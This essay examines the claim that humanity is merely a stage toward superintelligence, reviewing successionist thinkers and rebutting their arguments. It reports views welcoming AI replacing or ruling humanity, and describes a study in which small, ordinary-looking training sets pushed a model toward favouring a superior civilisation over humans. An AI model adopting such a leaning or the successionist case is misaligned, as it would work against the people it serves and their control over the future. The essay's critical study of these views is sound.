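# Is human civilisation only a means to superintelligence?

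## What would it mean for humanity to exist for the sake of superintelligence?

The stage claim is the view that humanity is merely a stage in a longer development, and that its worth lies in producing artificial superintelligence. Some scientists, technologists and philosophers hold this view, and others fear it is true. Elon Musk, for example, has worried that humans may be just the "boot loader" for digital superintelligence, which is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Defenders of the stage claim argue from the long history of the cosmos, the size and age of the universe, and the number of minds the future could hold. Successionism is a related view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to take humanity's place. The two views can be held separately, since a successionist can think that human lives matter a great deal in themselves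 and that AI lives would matter more.

"Superintelligence" has a fairly settled meaning. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. Companies and the scientific community don't qualify, because they are not intellects and do many things worse than one person does. The scientific community can't hold a real-time conversation, for example. Bostrom leaves open what such an intellect runs on and whether it is conscious. The definition concerns only ability, so a system could meet it without having any experiences. Whether such a system would be worth anything for its own sake is a further question.

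"For the sake of" needs more work.

### Means, ends and sources of value

If one thing exists for the sake of another, it is natural to think of the first as a means and the second as an end. A means has instrumental value, which is the value a thing has because it helps to bring about something else of value. An end has final value, which is the value a thing has for its own sake. Textbooks often contrast instrumental value with "intrinsic" value instead. Christine Korsgaard (1996) argued in *Two distinctions in goodness*, first published in 1983, that this conflates two questions. One is whether people value a thing as an end or as a means, and the other is where the thing's goodness comes from. Value is intrinsic if it comes from the thing's own internal properties and extrinsic if it comes from anywhere else.

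Korsgaard's best-known example is a mink coat. People who want one will not swap it for a plastic parka that keeps them warmer, so they can't value it only for its warmth. They want it much as they want travel or adventure. Yet the coat's value depends on bodies that feel cold, on prices and on symbolism, and it would be absurd to call it good by itself, so it seems to have final value with an extrinsic source. Happiness is a weightier example, which Langton (2007) takes from Kant in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*. Everyone values happiness for its own sake, but for Kant it is good only when accompanied by a good will. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, also hold that some final values are not intrinsic.

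Tucker argues in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat* that the famous examples fail. The coat is supposed to have value for its own sake partly because it is useful, but it is useful only because something else, such as warmth, has value. Since "because" is transitive, the coat's value derives from the value of something else and so is not final. Tucker suggests that people value such things sentimentally. The argument is fairly good for coats but matters less for human beings. If Tucker is right, humanity has final value only if something about it, such as happiness, knowledge or love, has value that derives from nothing else. If Korsgaard is right, humanity could also have final value because of its relations or its history.

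What the distinction does is block a quick inference. Suppose someone shows that human beings matter only to one another, and that nothing in the fabric of the universe marks them out as precious. That would make their value extrinsic. It would not make them a means to anything. Theunissen (2023), in *Explaining the Value of Human Beings*, defends a position of roughly this shape, on which the value of people is relational and not absolute, and still properly constrains what others may do to them. (Usage varies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) keeps the traditional word "intrinsic" for what Korsgaard calls final value, while noting the difference.)

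A thing can have both kinds of value. A woman who walks to work along a river uses the walk to get to the office, and she also enjoys it for what it is. If a colleague gives her a lift instead, the car does everything the walk did as a means, but she still loses something. Langton sees no reason why a thing can't have value in any combination of these ways. She also corrects Korsgaard by pointing out that instrumental value comes from a thing's effects, whether or not anyone appreciates them. Penicillin had instrumental value for millennia before anybody knew. Humanity could likewise have value as a means to superintelligence without anyone intending or noticing it.

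### Four readings of "stage"

The sentence "humanity is a stage on the way to superintelligence" can mean at least four different things, and a person can accept one while rejecting the rest.

On the causal reading, humanity comes before superintelligence and produces it. Bostrom made a forecast of this kind in a contribution to Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009). Bostrom wrote that biological brains might "cease to be the predominant nexus of Earthly intelligence" because artificial ones could run faster and copy themselves with all their predecessors' knowledge. An engineer who expects superintelligence soon and dreads it accepts the causal reading in full.

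On the functional reading, humanity's function is to produce superintelligence. Showing that humanity causes superintelligence would not establish this, because not every effect of a thing is its function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. Humanity produces many things, including landfill, radio waves and music, so the claim that one of them is its function needs further support, such as a designer's purpose or a history of selection like the one that explains hearts.

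The evaluative reading is that humanity's value lies in producing superintelligence. Having a function doesn't establish this either, since a thumbscrew has a function and the world is no better when it works well. The mild version of this reading is that humanity is valuable *for* producing superintelligence, and the severe version is that it is valuable *only* for that. The "merely" in the stage claim requires the severe version, but it is easy to argue for the mild one and then treat the severe one as established.

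The last reading is the practical one, on which others may use humanity up or let it die out. This is a claim about which actions are permissible, so a ranking of values alone can't settle it. Kant's ban on using people merely as means, for example, restricts what anyone may do to them, however valuable the goal.

### What it takes to be a valuable means

A thing has instrumental value only if it stands in the right causal relation to something worth having. Baard (2019), in *The Goodness of Means*, stresses that the causal link is necessary but not sufficient, since a cause gains no instrumental value from producing a worthless effect, however reliably it does so. If superintelligence had no value for its own sake and led to nothing worth having, humanity would gain no value from having built it.

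People usually justify building AI by the cures, wealth and knowledge it could bring human beings. Superintelligence is then the means and human lives are the end, which reverses the stage claim. The stage claim requires superintelligence to be the end, valuable for its own sake.

Suppose humanity brings about something good and also something bad, perhaps worse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers disagree about how to describe such cases. Some would call the cause both instrumentally good and instrumentally bad. Others consider only whether its effects are good as a whole, and still others also count what it prevents. If the effects must be judged as a whole, then showing that humanity leads to superintelligence is not enough to show that humanity is instrumentally valuable, because its other effects count too.

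Besides a worthwhile end, a means must make a real difference to the chance or the quality of that end. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow describes a view called comparativism, which measures the instrumental value of a choice by how much better the world goes with it than with some other option. The answer therefore changes with the option chosen for comparison. The view concerns choices, but the same thought applies to a species, and a simple formula brings it out. Let *p* be the chance that superintelligence arrives, and *v* its final value if it does. Write *H* for the history with humanity in it and *A* for some alternative history without. Then the value of humanity as a means, compared with *A*, is

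*p*(*H*) × *v*(*H*) − *p*(*A*) × *v*(*A*).

Humanity's value as a means depends heavily on *A*, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a superintelligence is worth 100 units and humanity has a 60% chance of producing one. If nobody else, on Earth or elsewhere, would ever have built one, humanity is worth 60 as a means. If another species, or a civilisation around another star, would have had a 50% chance, humanity is worth only 10. And if humans build theirs carelessly, so that it is worth only 70, while the others would have taken more care and built one worth 100, humanity's instrumental value is 42 minus 50, or −8.

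### How little the status amounts to

Meeting both conditions is not much of a distinction, because photosynthesis and the Sun meet them too. Photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen and feeds nearly everything that humans eat, and the Sun drives photosynthesis. Without them there would be no engineers and no computers. They are therefore as indispensable as humans to any superintelligence that humans build, and they have instrumental value in the same sense.

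A means may add nothing to the total value in the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a chain of things from A to Z, each good only because it leads to the next, except Z, which is good for its own sake. Only Z's value counts towards the total, so a shorter route that skipped a few letters would leave the world no worse. On the severe version of the stage claim, a world that reached the same superintelligence without anybody's childhood, friendships or music would likewise have lost nothing. Rønnow-Rasmussen (2002), in *Instrumental value*, reports that philosophers disagree over whether a means has value at all or only leads to something that does. On the second view, calling humanity instrumentally valuable means only that humanity leads to something valuable.

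Humanity could also stop being a means to superintelligence, just as builders take down scaffolding once the wall stands. How soon this happened would depend on whether superintelligence needed people only to create it or also to keep it going, for example by running power stations and repairing machines. Once it could manage without people, humanity would no longer have value as a means to it.

A thing's past usefulness might give it value that lasts after it has stopped being useful. Kagan (1998), in *Rethinking intrinsic value*, argues that the value a thing has for its own sake may depend partly on its instrumental value. His example is the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. Kagan suggests that, because the pen was used this way, the world is richer for its continued existence. By the same reasoning, a humanity that had produced superintelligence might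 be worth keeping for having done so. Tucker's objection to the coat applies to the pen too, and it would apply to humanity. Even if Kagan is right, humanity would be valuable only as a historical relic is, and most people who think that humanity matters don't mean that.

### The stage claim as an argument

Set out in steps, the case for the stage claim and for acting on it runs as follows.

1. Humanity leads to superintelligence.
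2. Superintelligence has very great final value.
3. Humanity makes a real difference to whether superintelligence arrives, or to how good it is.

So humanity is instrumentally valuable.

4. Humanity has no final value, or none that counts.

So humanity is merely instrumental: it has instrumental value and no final value.

5. It is permissible to use up, or let go of, what is merely instrumental.

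So it is permissible to use up humanity, or to let it go.

Premises 1 to 3 can show that humanity is instrumentally valuable, but not that it is merely instrumental, because they concern what humanity does for something else and not what it is worth apart from that. Only premise 4 supports the word "merely". Making premise 2 stronger doesn't help. If superintelligence were a million times more valuable than anyone supposes, humanity would be a million times more valuable as a means, but its final value would not change.

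That premise joins two different claims with an "or". If humanity has *no* final value, the second conclusion follows at once. If it has some, but too little to count beside superintelligence, then strictly speaking humanity is outweighed rather than merely a means. Being outweighed matters only when there is a choice to make. A person who wins the lottery has no reason to throw away the coins in her pocket. So the "none that counts" version needs a further claim, that humanity and superintelligence (or the best kind of superintelligence) cannot both continue, or that keeping humanity would mean giving up too much.

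Premise 4 also conflicts directly with the Kantian tradition. In a later paper, Korsgaard recalls her own argument that people must value humanity, meaning the capacity to choose ends by reason, because it is the condition of all other value. She reports that readers could not see why the condition of all value must itself be valuable. Their objection is reasonable, since oxygen is a condition of every human achievement and nobody infers that it is valuable for its own sake. But premise 4 needs a proof that humanity lacks final value, and the failure of Korsgaard's argument does not provide one. Premise 4 must also be consistent with premise 2, yet humans already appear to have some of whatever feature is supposed to give superintelligence its final value, whether consciousness, understanding or happiness. A defender must either name a feature that superintelligence would have and humans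 wholly lack, or weaken the claim that humans have no final value to the claim that they have none that counts.

Premise 5 is false as a general rule, even if it sounds obviously true of tools. Baard argues that if only one thing can bring about an end, people should treat that thing with about as much care as the end itself. If the end is worth 100, its only means deserves care worth 100. If any of three things would do, one option Baard considers is to give each a third of that care, and more as the others disappear. Baard also recommends caution with things that seem to have only instrumental value, because people make mistakes about what causes what and about what is valuable. So at the very least premise 5 should read "what is merely instrumental *and no longer needed*". Even then, the conclusion depends on premise 4, and if that premise were wrong, nobody could correct the error once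 humanity was gone.

The argument from cosmic history, that matter has been growing more complex and more intelligent for billions of years, mainly supports premise 1. A bolder version gives humanity a function and is meant to support premise 4 as well, on the assumption that a thing's worth lies entirely in its function. The argument is hard to reconcile with premise 3, because the more inevitable superintelligence is, whichever species exists, the closer *p*(*A*) comes to *p*(*H*) and the less difference humanity makes.

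The argument from the size and age of the universe is directed at premise 4. Its proponents take a cosmic standpoint, impartially assessing everything of value, everywhere and at all times, and conclude that a species so small and recent hardly matters. Arguments based on humanity being surpassed in intelligence are also directed at premise 4.

The number of possible future minds bears on premise 2 because it makes the value at stake enormous. It also supplies the "none that counts" half of premise 4 when combined with the total view, on which an outcome is better the greater the sum of well-being in it, whoever has it. The idea that successors might have better lives than humans supports the step to using humanity up or letting it go, through replaceability, the view that a being's loss is made good if another being with at least as good a life takes its place. Replaceability does not require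 the strong form of premise 4, because someone who accepts replaceability can grant that every human life has final value and still conclude that nothing is lost overall when lives at least as good replace human ones.

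## Who has called humanity a stage on the way to machine minds, and why?

### From Butler to de Garis

Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, gave the idea its first well-known statement in 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. In "Darwin among the Machines", a letter to a Christchurch newspaper, Butler described machines as a new kind of life that humans breed and that evolves much faster than plants and animals. Butler wrote that "we are ourselves creating our own successors", and predicted that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. The machines would treat humans well, and their greater self-control would make them morally better than humans. Yet the letter ends by calling for war to the death against every machine. It is partly a joke, so it's hard to tell how much of it Butler meant. Two years later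 Butler published "Lucubratio Ebria", which describes machines as extra limbs that make people more capable.

In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), the crystallographer J. D. Bernal expected humanity's successors to be people who had remade themselves. Surgeons would move brains out of bodies and into mechanical housings, then link brain to brain, and minds might eventually run on something else altogether. People who refused would stay behind on Earth, which might become "a human zoo" whose inhabitants never noticed their keepers. Bernal also thought the mechanised people might reduce the numbers of the rest in self-defence. Because Bernal's successors start out as human beings, they might not replace humanity any more than an adult replaces the child she used to be, so it is not obvious that humanity is merely a stage in this account.

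In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, forecast a "postbiological" world in which machines would maintain and improve themselves without human help. He borrowed a theory about the origin of life, that the first genes were clay crystals and DNA later took over from them. He thought human culture was about to outgrow DNA in the same way. In *Robot* (1999), he argued that because the machines would be "ourselves in more potent form" and humanity's best hope for a long future, people should give them every advantage and then "bow out when we can no longer contribute", after a comfortable retirement at the machines' expense.

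Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, asked in *Scientific American* in 1994, "Will Robots Inherit the Earth?" Minsky's answer was yes, but they will be our children. Most of the essay is about the limits of human bodies and brains, and about replacing their parts with better ones. It ends by arguing that countless creatures lived and died in the evolution that produced human minds, and that people have a duty to make sure all this work does not go to waste. The premise is moving, but it doesn't settle whether machines should take over. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher who opposes succession, draws the opposite conclusion from nearly the same premise. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit argues that going extinct would betray the generations who struggled and made sacrifices so that people could exist.

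In *The Artilect War* (2005), the AI researcher Hugo de Garis divides people into "Cosmists", who want to build godlike machines, and "Terrans", who want to stop them. He predicts that their dispute will end in a war that kills billions. De Garis sided with the Cosmists, with misgivings, which shows that a person can fear succession by machines and still favour it.

### The boot loader

On 3 August 2014, Musk posted, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence," adding that this was unfortunately "increasingly probable". *The Silicon Man*, an essay in the technology magazine *Arena*, reproduces the post, although some reports date it to 2019. On 2 April 2025, Musk wrote that "it increasingly appears that humanity is a biological bootloader for digital superintelligence".

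In October 2026 Musk posted a third version, writing that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects some of the reactions, including that of the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who took the post to mean that Musk is "ready to replace humans with machines". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) was milder, and treated the post as a new version of the old warning from someone who still has concerns about AI safety. Musk doesn't say in the post what would happen to people, but he calls the outcome a success, which he did not do in the two earlier posts. He has therefore moved from fearing or predicting the outcome to apparently welcoming at least part of it. Marcus may be right about Musk, but a person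 could want superintelligence to reach the stars and also want humans to go on living on Earth.

Comparing humanity to a boot loader implies more than the forecast that humans will build superintelligence. A programmer writes a boot loader for one purpose, to copy the operating system into memory and hand over control, which suggests that humanity has a purpose too. People want a boot loader only for what it loads, which suggests that humans have no final value. After handing over control, it does nothing until the next restart, which suggests that people should step aside. Musk doesn't argue for any of these claims in his posts. Someone who accepts the same forecast could just as well compare humanity to a parent, a teacher or the inventor of the printing press, and each comparison would suggest a different status.

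The analogy also fits badly in its details. A boot loader loads an operating system that programmers have already written, whereas humans would have to invent superintelligence. It would also be foolish to delete a boot loader once the system was running, because the computer would not start again without it.

*The Silicon Man* defends the role by pointing out that people "bootload" for one another all the time. Immigrants arriving at Ellis Island gave up their old lives for their children's sake, and early physicists laid the foundations of industries they never saw. These examples show that lives can have instrumental value, but not that they have no other value, since nobody thinks that an immigrant whose children did badly had lived for nothing.

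### Speciesism and worthy successors

According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the Google co-founder Larry Page accused Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 because Musk disagreed with him that people should let digital minds take over. The word comes from animal ethics, where it means favouring one's own species simply because it is one's own. The story became public mostly through Musk and people close to him, so it's hard to tell whether Page thought digital minds should replace people or only that nobody should hold digital minds back.

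The charge has some force. If digital minds can suffer or enjoy things, it would be arbitrary to ignore their interests because they run on silicon. People should then give equal weight to equal interests, but that does not require them to hand the planet over to digital minds.

By September 2025 there was an event for people who take Page's side. Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences about a "Worthy Successor", meaning an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace humanity. Vox sent a reporter, who could name only the keynote speakers. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, and so did people from think tanks that help to shape US policy on AI. Faggella told the audience that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. Humanity is a torch that carries this flame,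 and if AI could carry it much further, people should let it. (Faggella has a fuller theory of what makes a successor worthy, built on a notion called "potentia".)

The torch metaphor resembles the boot loader one, but it exposes a slight weakness in the argument. A torch is separate from its flame, so people can throw it out once they have lit another. Consciousness is not separate from human lives in that way, so Faggella can claim only that AI would contain more of it. Humanity would then have value beyond its use as a means to AI, although AI's value would outweigh it.

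The guests did not all agree. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. One biologist hoped that people would merge with AI, and expected only a select group to make the transition. A researcher from a major AI company thought it acceptable if no humans survived, because AI systems had learned from human writing and so the human spirit would live on in them. This argument is weak even as consolation, because nobody would say a town had survived a flood that drowned everyone in it but spared the library.

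The label "successionist" doesn't comfortably fit people who want to merge with machines. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, complains that the label obscures a much larger group, who want posthumans to take over from biological humans but want to become those posthumans themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds to computers. Many of them reject giving the world to an unrelated AI. Torres, a fierce critic of both groups, thinks the difference matters little because biological humanity loses its place either way. But it does matter for the claim that humanity is a stage on the way to machine minds, because someone who hopes to live for a million years as software doesn't regard herself as a means to someone else's good.

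The table below sorts the authors by the four readings of "stage". A dash means that the author makes no clear claim.

| Author | Does humanity produce the successors? | Is that its function? | Does its value lie in that? | May humans give way? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler (1863) | Yes | – | – | No, people should destroy the machines |
| Bernal | Yes, by remaking itself | – | – | Left open |
| Moravec | Yes | – | Partly | Yes, after a retirement |
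| Minsky | Yes, partly by remaking itself | A duty, not a function | Partly | Yes, as parents do |
| De Garis | Yes | – | The machines would matter far more | Yes, with misgivings |
| Musk, 2014 and 2025 | Increasingly likely | Only through the metaphor | – | – (in 2014 he hoped for more) |
| Musk, 2026 | Yes | Only through the metaphor | Partly | – |
| Page, as reported | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Faggella | Yes | – | Largely | Yes |
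| Arena | Yes | Yes | Partly | Largely resigned to it |

All of these writers accept the first reading, even Butler, who wanted to smash the machines. Only *The Silicon Man* argues for the second at any length. None of them clearly asserts the severe version of the third, that humanity is valuable *only* for what it produces. Even *The Silicon Man*, which calls building superintelligence the purpose of the species, allows that individuals will go on finding meaning in their own lives. The full stage claim is therefore less common than talk of boot loaders and torches suggests, since writers who use these metaphors usually stop short of it.

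### How common is the view?

Nobody has polled people on whether humanity is a stage on the way to machine minds, so the available evidence is indirect. The most systematic evidence comes from *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), which examines what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about the risks of AI. The study used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions, with the reasoning behind each, from 493 episodes released between April 2018 and March 2026. Of these conclusions, 209 concerned existential risk. Six speakers argued, seven times in total, that AI makes humans obsolete and becomes the successor species. Another two argued that biological intelligence is a brief phase, since machines can hibernate and repair themselves while humans can't. The study classes both arguments as pessimistic.

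Endorsements are harder to find. Four speakers took comfort in thinking that AI could carry life from Earth, and a human legacy, into space even if biological humans died. Another, who came about as close to successionism as anyone in the catalogue, thought extinction by AI less bad than extinction by a biological catastrophe, because an AI would probably have some higher purpose and the universe could carry on doing something interesting.

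Koçak and colleagues also asked what optimists and pessimists disagreed about. On existential risk, differences over values made up about 11% of the basic disagreements, less than the 17% expected from how often the guests' arguments appealed to values. Most disagreements were about forecasts or about what causes what. If many guests had thought that replacing humanity would be fine, there should have been more disagreement over whether extinction is bad. But one host chose the guests, and few people would announce a taboo opinion to a large audience, so we can't use these numbers to estimate the share of AI researchers who hold that view.

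Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, reports a much larger figure for a related view. The writer Ruxandra Teslo estimates that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports "handover", which means giving an all-powerful AI ultimate control over humanity's future. Williams adds that Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has denied that he or the company supports it. Handover concerns who should rule and leaves open what people are worth. Someone might want a benevolent AI in charge because it would look after human beings well. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an AI developer who expects such an outcome and doesn't prefer it, but thinks it much better than everyone dying. Accepting it for that reason does not make him a successionist.

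Shapiro (2026) used to hold the view that humans are a stepping stone. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro calls its supporters a growing but still small chorus. This is an impression, not a measurement, but it fits the other evidence.

### Why it appeals to people

Kulveit has the most developed explanation, which is that successionism relieves distress. Most people who build advanced AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, but they also want to think of themselves as good. It is sad to expect machines to outdo everything people are proud of, and frightening to think about extinction. People also want to be on the winning side of history, and for centuries they have had good reason to associate new technology with better lives. Successionism relieves all these tensions at once by letting its believers see themselves as heroes, with history on their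 side and a good future ahead. Kulveit predicts that it will become more attractive as powerful AI gets closer, and that it will appeal more to people who know the builders of that AI.

According to Kulveit, people usually put such an idea together from older sources. Kulveit lists contempt for humans as cruel and irrational apes, guilt about what humans have done to nature, campaigns against racism and speciesism, the thought that AIs are our children, and belief in an inevitable march of progress. Another is the celebration of speed and strength, which Kulveit traces to Nietzsche and the Italian Futurists.

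The account is plausible for some people in AI companies, but it has gaps as a general explanation. Moravec published *Mind Children* in 1988, when nobody was running a superintelligence project that they could feel guilty about. A person who has never worried about AI has no distress to relieve. Kulveit grants that other, far more popular beliefs relieve the same distress, such as the belief that the risk is low or that it is better for the good guys to build superintelligence first. So the account explains why an anxious engineer might want some comforting belief, but not why a few engineers choose this one.

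The need for meaning may explain more. *The Silicon Man* says openly that part of the attraction is religious. People want a meaning of life that is cosmic in scale, touches their daily lives and puts them on the side of good, and according to the essay, only religions have offered all three so far. Building superintelligence looks like a candidate. It would matter on the scale of the galaxy, and it would be personal, since the systems learn from whatever people have written, down to stray Reddit threads. The essay also recalls a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined people discovering that aliens had bred them for food. That would give human life a purpose, but hardly anybody would accept it as the meaning of their life. The example shows that people want a purpose worth serving, so anyone who calls humanity a stage has to establish that superintelligence would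 be worth serving.

Kulveit suggests that AI systems may help to spread milder versions, such as talk of human–AI partnership or cosmic evolution. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an indirectly relevant experiment. The researchers wrote 75 questions that set humanity against a more advanced civilisation, such as the alien Trisolarans of the *Three-Body* novels, and had another model score each answer from 0 to 1 by how clearly it favoured the other civilisation. Before any further training, a small open model hardly ever did so, averaging below 0.06. The researchers then found more than 500 small training sets, of about 150 examples each, that raised the score, and many of them looked like ordinary training data. The increases were often modest, and the questions are not specifically about AI, but the result suggests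 that a developer could give a model a leaning of this kind without noticing.

### Does explaining a belief discredit it?

Even if Kulveit is right that people come to successionism because it makes them feel better, successionism could still be true. A mother may believe her son is innocent because she loves him. Her belief is poor evidence that he is, but he may still be innocent, and the way to find out is to check his alibi.

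To discredit a belief by its causes, a critic has to show that those causes would have produced it whether or not it was true, and that its holders have no other good reason for it. Kulveit's account partly supports the first point, but he doesn't try to show the second. He says the essay is about why such ideas spread, not whether they are true, though he does think successionism is false and dangerous and lists counterarguments. A successionist argument based on the number of future minds, for example, still needs to be answered on its merits.

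A successionist can use the same method to explain away people's horror at human extinction just as easily as Kulveit explains away successionism. Natural selection favours animals that want to live and that protect their young and their allies, and everyone who has considered whether humanity matters has been a human with something to lose. People would therefore feel that humanity is precious whether or not it is precious from a cosmic standpoint.

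In "The Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason" (2012), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution easily explains why people favour themselves and their families. The belief that everyone's good matters equally is harder to explain this way, since caring about distant strangers doesn't help anyone leave more descendants, so they conclude that this belief more probably comes from reason. They were not writing about AI, but a successionist could extend the argument to species and say that loyalty to humanity is an evolved prejudice, while the cosmic standpoint comes from reason.

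Guy Kahane gives a good reply in "Evolution and Impartiality" (2014). Impartiality only tells people to count everyone's good equally, not what is good. They need further beliefs for that, such as that pleasure is good and pain is bad, and evolution explains those about as easily as it explains anything. The reply is a particular problem for successionists, because the stage claim requires superintelligence to have very great final value. People who believe it has such value do so because they value consciousness, knowledge or happiness, and they value those things with an evolved human brain. If evolutionary origins discredit the belief that human lives matter, they also discredit the belief that superintelligence has the final value that the stage claim requires.

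These explanations do help us decide how much to trust opinions that come without arguments. Several AI researchers at a symposium are content for machines to replace humanity, but this is weak evidence that it would be good, because their careers and self-respect are at stake. Nearly everyone else finds the idea repugnant, which is also weak evidence about what matters from the cosmic standpoint, because their lives are at stake. But their objection matters even if it is poor evidence, because they would be the ones replaced, and it is normally wrong to do something drastic to people who refuse it, even if their reasons for refusing are biased.

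## Does the history of the universe give humanity a function?

Most writers who call humanity a stage predict that it will produce superintelligence, but few argue that this is its purpose. Those who come closest appeal to the history of the universe. They say that matter formed stars, then living things, then minds, and that machine minds come next.

### Sutton's four stages

The computer scientist Richard Sutton shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in his field, for work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn rewards. In the September 2025 podcast episode *Richard Sutton*, he told Dwarkesh Patel that from "the point of view of the universe" there are four great stages: first dust and stars, then planets, then life, then designed entities.

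Sutton groups humans with plants and animals as replicators, rather than giving them a stage of their own. Replicators can copy themselves without understanding how they work. Parents, for example, can have an intelligent child while knowing nothing about how intelligence works. Designers who understood intelligence could change a mind deliberately and quickly, and the minds they designed could design others. Sutton thinks people should be proud to bring this about.

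He also argues, in four steps, that succession is inevitable.

1. No government or organisation runs the world, and people don't agree about how to run it.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four steps, but some are stronger than others. The first is true, yet countries sometimes stop doing something dangerous without a world government. They cut their emissions of CFCs, the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the London Review of Books' *Our Cyborg Progeny* reports that the layer has begun to recover. AI is a harder case, because no country lost its military edge by giving up CFCs. Still, the example shows that a lack of central control doesn't make an outcome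 inevitable.

The second step may be unnecessary. Engineers train today's AI systems without fully understanding the result, and they might reach superintelligence the same way. Machines could then succeed humans, but this would not be the change from replication to design that Sutton celebrates, because people would still be making minds they don't understand, as parents do. The third step is plausible. As Patel points out, the Go program AlphaGo beat the best human players and its successor AlphaZero would beat AlphaGo every time, so human ability is not the upper limit, at least in Go.

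The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. That step seems to hold for species, since humans have far more power than chimpanzees, but less clearly for individuals, since the cleverest physicists seldom run countries. Even if it is true, humanity could lose first place and still survive, just as ants remain abundant alongside humans.

Sutton's conclusion is also milder than it first sounds. The successors could be "augmented humans", people who have used AI to enhance themselves. Like Bernal's, they might not replace humanity. Sutton also wants any change to be voluntary. This condition is attractive but hard to reconcile with an inevitable succession. If the succession will happen whatever people decide, they might choose how to take part in it, but they cannot refuse it.

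### Lovelock's Novacene

James Lovelock was an independent scientist best known for the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things and their surroundings form a single system that keeps the Earth habitable. In *Novacene* (2019), he predicted that electronic beings would soon take over from humans as the ones who understand the universe. He called them cyborgs, although they would have no flesh. Resurgence quotes him as writing that the planet became able to know itself 300,000 years ago, and that people are about to "hand the gift of knowing on".

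Lovelock sees no way for electronic life to assemble itself from the chemicals on a young planet. It needs a "midwife", which on Earth is humanity. In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (Nautilus, 2020), an extract from the book, he adds that if anyone had built such beings before, they would have spread everywhere by now and astronomers would have noticed them. He concludes that humans are the first and only intelligence in the universe. If so, humanity makes an enormous difference to whether superintelligence ever exists, which would greatly raise humanity's value as a means. But astronomers might have seen no electronic beings because those beings don't spread, or because they use too little energy for a telescope to detect.

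It's less clear that Lovelock gives humanity a function. He writes that *if* the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler are right that the universe exists to produce and sustain intelligent life, humans are playing a part like that of the first photosynthesisers, which prepared the Earth for later life. He doesn't argue that they are right, and when he mentions the purpose of the universe, he adds "whatever that may be". The science writer John Gribbin, in *When Computers Rule the World*, sensibly puts "purpose" in quotation marks when describing the role Lovelock gives humankind.

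### The "will of the universe"

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement to advance technology, above all AI, as fast as possible. Jezos and bayeslord (2022), both writing under pseudonyms, set out its cosmology in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. "Beff Jezos" is the physicist Guillaume Verdon. *Why e/acc Is Right with Beff Jezos (Guillaume Verdon)* (Adams and Hoffman, 2024) describes him as a founding father of the movement.

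The argument begins with dissipative adaptation, the physicist Jeremy England's idea about how matter rearranges itself when energy flows through it. Verdon and his co-author infer that futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy (roughly, disorder) are exponentially more likely. Living things do this, and do more of it when they multiply. Intelligence helps them find resources. Companies, states and markets are larger organisms that do the same. So e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe" towards bigger and smarter civilisations. It has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and Verdon believes that consciousness will have to move into other materials to reach the stars.

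The physics supports only a weaker claim. By the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system never falls on average, but the law doesn't specify how fast entropy rises or by what process. Sunlight that lands on bare, dark rock becomes waste heat just as surely as sunlight that lands on a solar farm, so even if the universe did have a will to produce entropy, it wouldn't need a civilisation to do so.

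Another problem with treating a physical tendency as a will that people could follow or resist is that everything people do obeys thermodynamics. A government that banned AI would be obeying it, and so would the protesters outside a data centre. People therefore can't use physics to decide which side to take. The notes also contain a more ordinary argument against heavy regulation, that varied and competitive markets discover useful things that central planners miss. That argument deserves an answer, but it doesn't depend on the universe having a will.

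### What would give humanity a function?

Philosophers of biology have several theories of what a function is, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) describes the main ones. Most are meant to distinguish a thing's function, such as the heart's pumping, from its other effects, such as the heart's thumping. They are also meant to allow for malfunction, so that a heart that fails to pump still has pumping as its function.

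The simplest source of a function is a designer's intention. A corkscrew is for pulling corks because somebody made it for that, and Plato thought a divine craftsman made living things in much the same way. None of the three arguments includes a designer of humanity, but in all three, humans design superintelligence. On this theory, the machines rather than humanity would have a function, and it would be whatever people built them to do. People could adopt building superintelligence as their common purpose, but they would have to agree on it, and the first step of Sutton's argument is that they don't agree.

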